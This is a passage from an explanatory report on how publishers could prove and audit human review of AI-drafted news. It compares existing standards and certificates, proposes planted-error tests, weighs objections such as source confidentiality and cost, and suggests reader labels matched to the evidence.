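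The published results should give the number of texts tested, the definition of a serious error, the share of each type of error that reviewers caught, and how many sound passages they made worse. The auditor should publish the results even if the publisher does badly.

### What existing schemes verify

Translators have a detailed standard for checking machine-written text. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) published ISO 18587 for translation companies and their clients. It sets requirements for "full post-editing", in which a person corrects a machine translation until it is comparable to a human one, and for the competence of the people who do this work. Post-editors work with the source, the machine's output and the final text, the same three texts an auditor would want from a newsroom.

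Translation companies can obtain certification under the standard. Crossley explains in *ISO 18587*, an article for a British translation trade association, that certification shows clients a company takes a regulated approach. Clients learn that qualified people follow a set process, but not how many errors those people miss. ISO also uses "verification" to mean a project manager's confirmation that the job meets its specifications, which is narrower than readers might expect. Comparing the translation with the original is called "revision".

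ISO is updating the standard for generative AI. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists a draft whose title replaces "machine translation output" with "non-human translation output". The draft was open for comment until 11 November. The title indicates that the draft is still about translation, so it wouldn't cover an article that AI wrote from scratch.

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders proposed, has a standard for whole news organisations. According to its *FAQ*, the standard has 130 criteria, an outside firm audits each applicant, and certificates last two years. Anyone can read the outlets' reports. But the scheme assesses an outlet's procedures and is "not a fact-checking service for individual stories".

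CEN's *Journalism Trust Initiative* (2019), the original text of the standard, requires little of a review. It uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for what is permitted. An outlet *shall* have a systematic process to ensure its content is accurate, but verifying the content is only something that process *may* include. The outlet *should* identify a story's authors or record who they were. It *shall* also have a way to review its editorial processes periodically. It could use a yearly seeded-error test for this, but the standard doesn't require one.

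The standard is stricter than EU law on disclosure. Certified outlets must indicate any news that algorithms generated "wholly or partly", and the clause makes no exception for text that a person has reviewed. A certified newspaper that relied on the EU exemption to leave an AI-drafted article unlabelled would comply with the AI Act but not with this clause.

The public reports consist partly of yes-or-no answers about policy. In the report that the Journalism Trust Initiative (2025) published for KRIK, a Serbian investigative news site, the outlet answered "Yes" when asked whether its guidelines require a clear distinction between news and opinion. An auditor certified the outlet, so the answers are more than unsupported claims, but they don't show how often an editor makes a mistake.

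The Alliance for Audited Media, a non-profit that audits media companies, offers a newer American certificate specifically for AI. Its *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide* describes a yearly review of a publisher's AI policies, staff training and human oversight. The auditors also check samples of AI-generated content for the required disclosures, but not for errors that editors missed. The organisation names only the companies that pass. Since its auditors already collect samples, they could also ask for the original drafts and measure what the editors caught.

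C2PA is an open technical standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin, known as content credentials. IPTC's *Media Provenance* explains that software can use these credentials to confirm that an item comes from a verified news publisher and that nobody has tampered with it. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps the list of verified publishers. Its *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* names the BBC and Agence France-Presse among those involved.

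These credentials could prove that the published text is the reviewed one if the publisher signed the article at the moment of approval. If the publisher signs after a tool has rewritten the approved text, the signature is still valid, but it covers a version that nobody reviewed. IPTC says its publisher certificates confirm an organisation's identity and do not assess its editorial position.

Publishing software can produce records automatically. In *A newsroom's survival guide to the EU AI Act's Article 50*, Labrador CMS, which makes software for news sites, announced a feature that logs when a journalist edits AI-drafted text. It planned to introduce the feature before 2 December 2026. The company warns publishers that they may one day have to "prove the human review happened, not just that it could have". It also points out that reviewing an article doesn't cover its translations, so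 each one needs its own check.

A log of edits is weak proof of review, though, because an editor who checks 15 claims and finds nothing to change may leave no entry. The software would need a place for reviewers to enter what they checked, as in Patel's record.

The Made by Humans certificate behind Press Gazette's badge covers who wrote an article, not whether it is accurate. Its detectors, which include Pangram according to Ponsford, flag suspicious text, and an editor has to review the article before overriding a flag. An article with a wrong date would still pass if the journalist made the mistake. Even proving that a human wrote an article is difficult, as the Reuters Institute's *A human wrote this* notes in describing several organisations' attempts.

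Press Gazette calls itself "independently verified", but Abu-Fadel reports that it developed the verification system through a joint venture it half owns. Other companies supply the detectors, which provides some independence, but an outside auditor would provide more. The design is still useful because each certificate is a page that readers can open from the article, and the system keeps a record of the checks behind it. A publisher could use the same design to show readers which facts an editor checked.

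### Objections to auditing

One objection is that a log doesn't prove the reviewer paid attention. Patel could write "Correct" beside every claim without opening the minutes. An auditor who rechecked the claims would catch this only where the draft was wrong, because an invented "Correct" beside a true claim looks the same as an honest one. If the drafts are mostly accurate, most of a lazy reviewer's entries will pass the audit.

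Planted errors close much of this gap, since an inattentive reviewer will miss them. The log is still useful because it makes the publisher's claim specific. "Reviewed by our editors" is hard to disprove, but "compared with page 3 of the finance report" is a lie if Patel never opened the report. People may be more reluctant to sign a specific lie. Asking reviewers for written reasons may also make them more attentive.

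The publisher might accidentally print a planted error, and a wrong dose in a health article could hurt someone. The simplest safeguard is for the publishing system to keep a list of the altered drafts, block them from publication, and swap in the clean version once the reviewer has finished.

Suppose this block fails once in every 1,000 attempts. If reviewers miss 5 percent of planted errors, a round of 60 has about a 0.3 percent chance of letting one reach readers. If they miss two-thirds, as the physicians in Biro's study did, the chance is about 4 percent, so the risk is highest at the publishers whose reviewers most need testing.

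Hospitals shouldn't take that risk with live messages to patients. They can test doctors on invented or past cases, as Biro's team did, though people may read more carefully in a simulation. The two-reviewer method avoids the risk because it plants no errors.

Publishers will also try to score well on audits without reviewing well. They could warn staff that a test is coming, give the test drafts to their best editor, or reclassify serious errors as minor ones. A reviewer could catch more planted errors by rewriting every doubtful sentence, but this would also make some correct sentences worse.

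An auditor can prevent some gaming by choosing the dates and drafts in secret, changing the planted errors each time, defining serious errors in advance and counting the passages that reviewers make worse. Some gaming will remain, as it does with school exams and financial audits, but the measures publishers already use, such as the number of drafts edited or approved, are even easier to inflate.

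The objection about confidential sources is more serious. A record that names the person who confirmed a claim could get that person fired or arrested. Even a record without names could help an investigator identify who sent a leaked document if it shows when a reporter opened it. A publisher can't hand over a record it never made, so keeping fewer records does protect sources.

But much AI-drafted text comes from minutes, press releases and articles that are already public, and recording those sources endangers nobody. For the rest, the entry could read only "confidential source, known to the news editor". The publisher could leave its most sensitive stories out of the audit, provided the auditor reports how many were left out. The Journalism Trust Initiative already lets outlets withhold sensitive information, but its standard requires them to explain why they are withholding details for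 safety and forbids using safety as an excuse.

Audits are hardest for small publishers because they publish few articles. Suppose a local site publishes five AI-drafted articles a day and an auditor plants an error in one of every 50 drafts, so that the test resembles ordinary work. Planting 60 errors would take 600 days, and by then the site may have changed both its editor and its AI model. Twelve similar sites could complete the test together in 50 days, but the result would describe the group, not any single site.

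Rechecking published articles is faster but expensive. If 300 random articles contain no serious errors, the rule of three puts the residual error rate below about 1 percent. At 15 claims per article and $2.50 per check, roughly what Niwa and colleagues paid, this would cost $11,250. Checking 30 articles would cost about $1,100, but finding no serious errors would only put the rate below about 10 percent.

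Existing schemes have found ways to share such costs. The Alliance for Audited Media (2026) now includes its AI certificate in every publisher's membership, and its *AAM Assurance Outlook* argues that the certificate also helps publishers stand out to advertisers. Outlets pay for their own Journalism Trust Initiative audits, though donors may help. The initiative's standard has special clauses for very small outlets and individual journalists.

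When an outlet chooses and pays its auditor, as it does under the Journalism Trust Initiative, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A press council could reduce that incentive by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors.

A small site that can't afford an audit can still keep records like Patel's, which mostly take a few minutes to type. It can also use a more modest label.

### Labels that match the evidence

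A publisher can claim only as much as its evidence supports. These example labels are for an AI-drafted health article.

| Evidence | Example label |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the text | "Drafted by AI. Nobody has checked this article." |
| The publisher checks a sample | "Drafted by AI. Our editors check one in ten of these articles, and did not check this one." |
| An editor read the text but checked no facts | "Drafted by AI. An editor read this article but did not check the facts." |
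| A named, competent person reviewed the substance, but kept no record | "Drafted by AI. Our health editor, Ruth Klein, tells us she checked the main facts." |
| A per-item record and matching fingerprints | "Drafted by AI. Ruth Klein checked 14 claims in this version. See her sources and changes." |
| The same, plus the publisher's own test | "In our own tests this year, our health editors corrected 51 of 60 serious errors planted in AI drafts." |
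| The same test, run by an independent auditor | "In an independent test this year, our health editors corrected 51 of 60 serious errors planted in AI drafts. Read the auditor's report." |

None of these labels states that the article is accurate. Even the independent test measured the editors only as a group, and Ruth Klein may be better or worse than her colleagues. The test used only 60 errors, so the editors' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 92 percent.

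Readers who see "51 of 60" might also mistakenly conclude that 15 percent of the site's articles are wrong. If the auditor has also found that 2 percent of the drafts contain a serious error, an 85 percent catch rate leaves errors in about 0.3 percent of the published articles, as long as the editors add none. "We estimate that about 3 in 1,000 of these articles contain a serious error" would be more useful to readers than a catch rate.

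A publisher that prints such a figure may look worse than a far less careful competitor whose label reads only "reviewed by our editors". Advertisers, regulators or news apps could reduce that disadvantage by asking both publishers for their test results.
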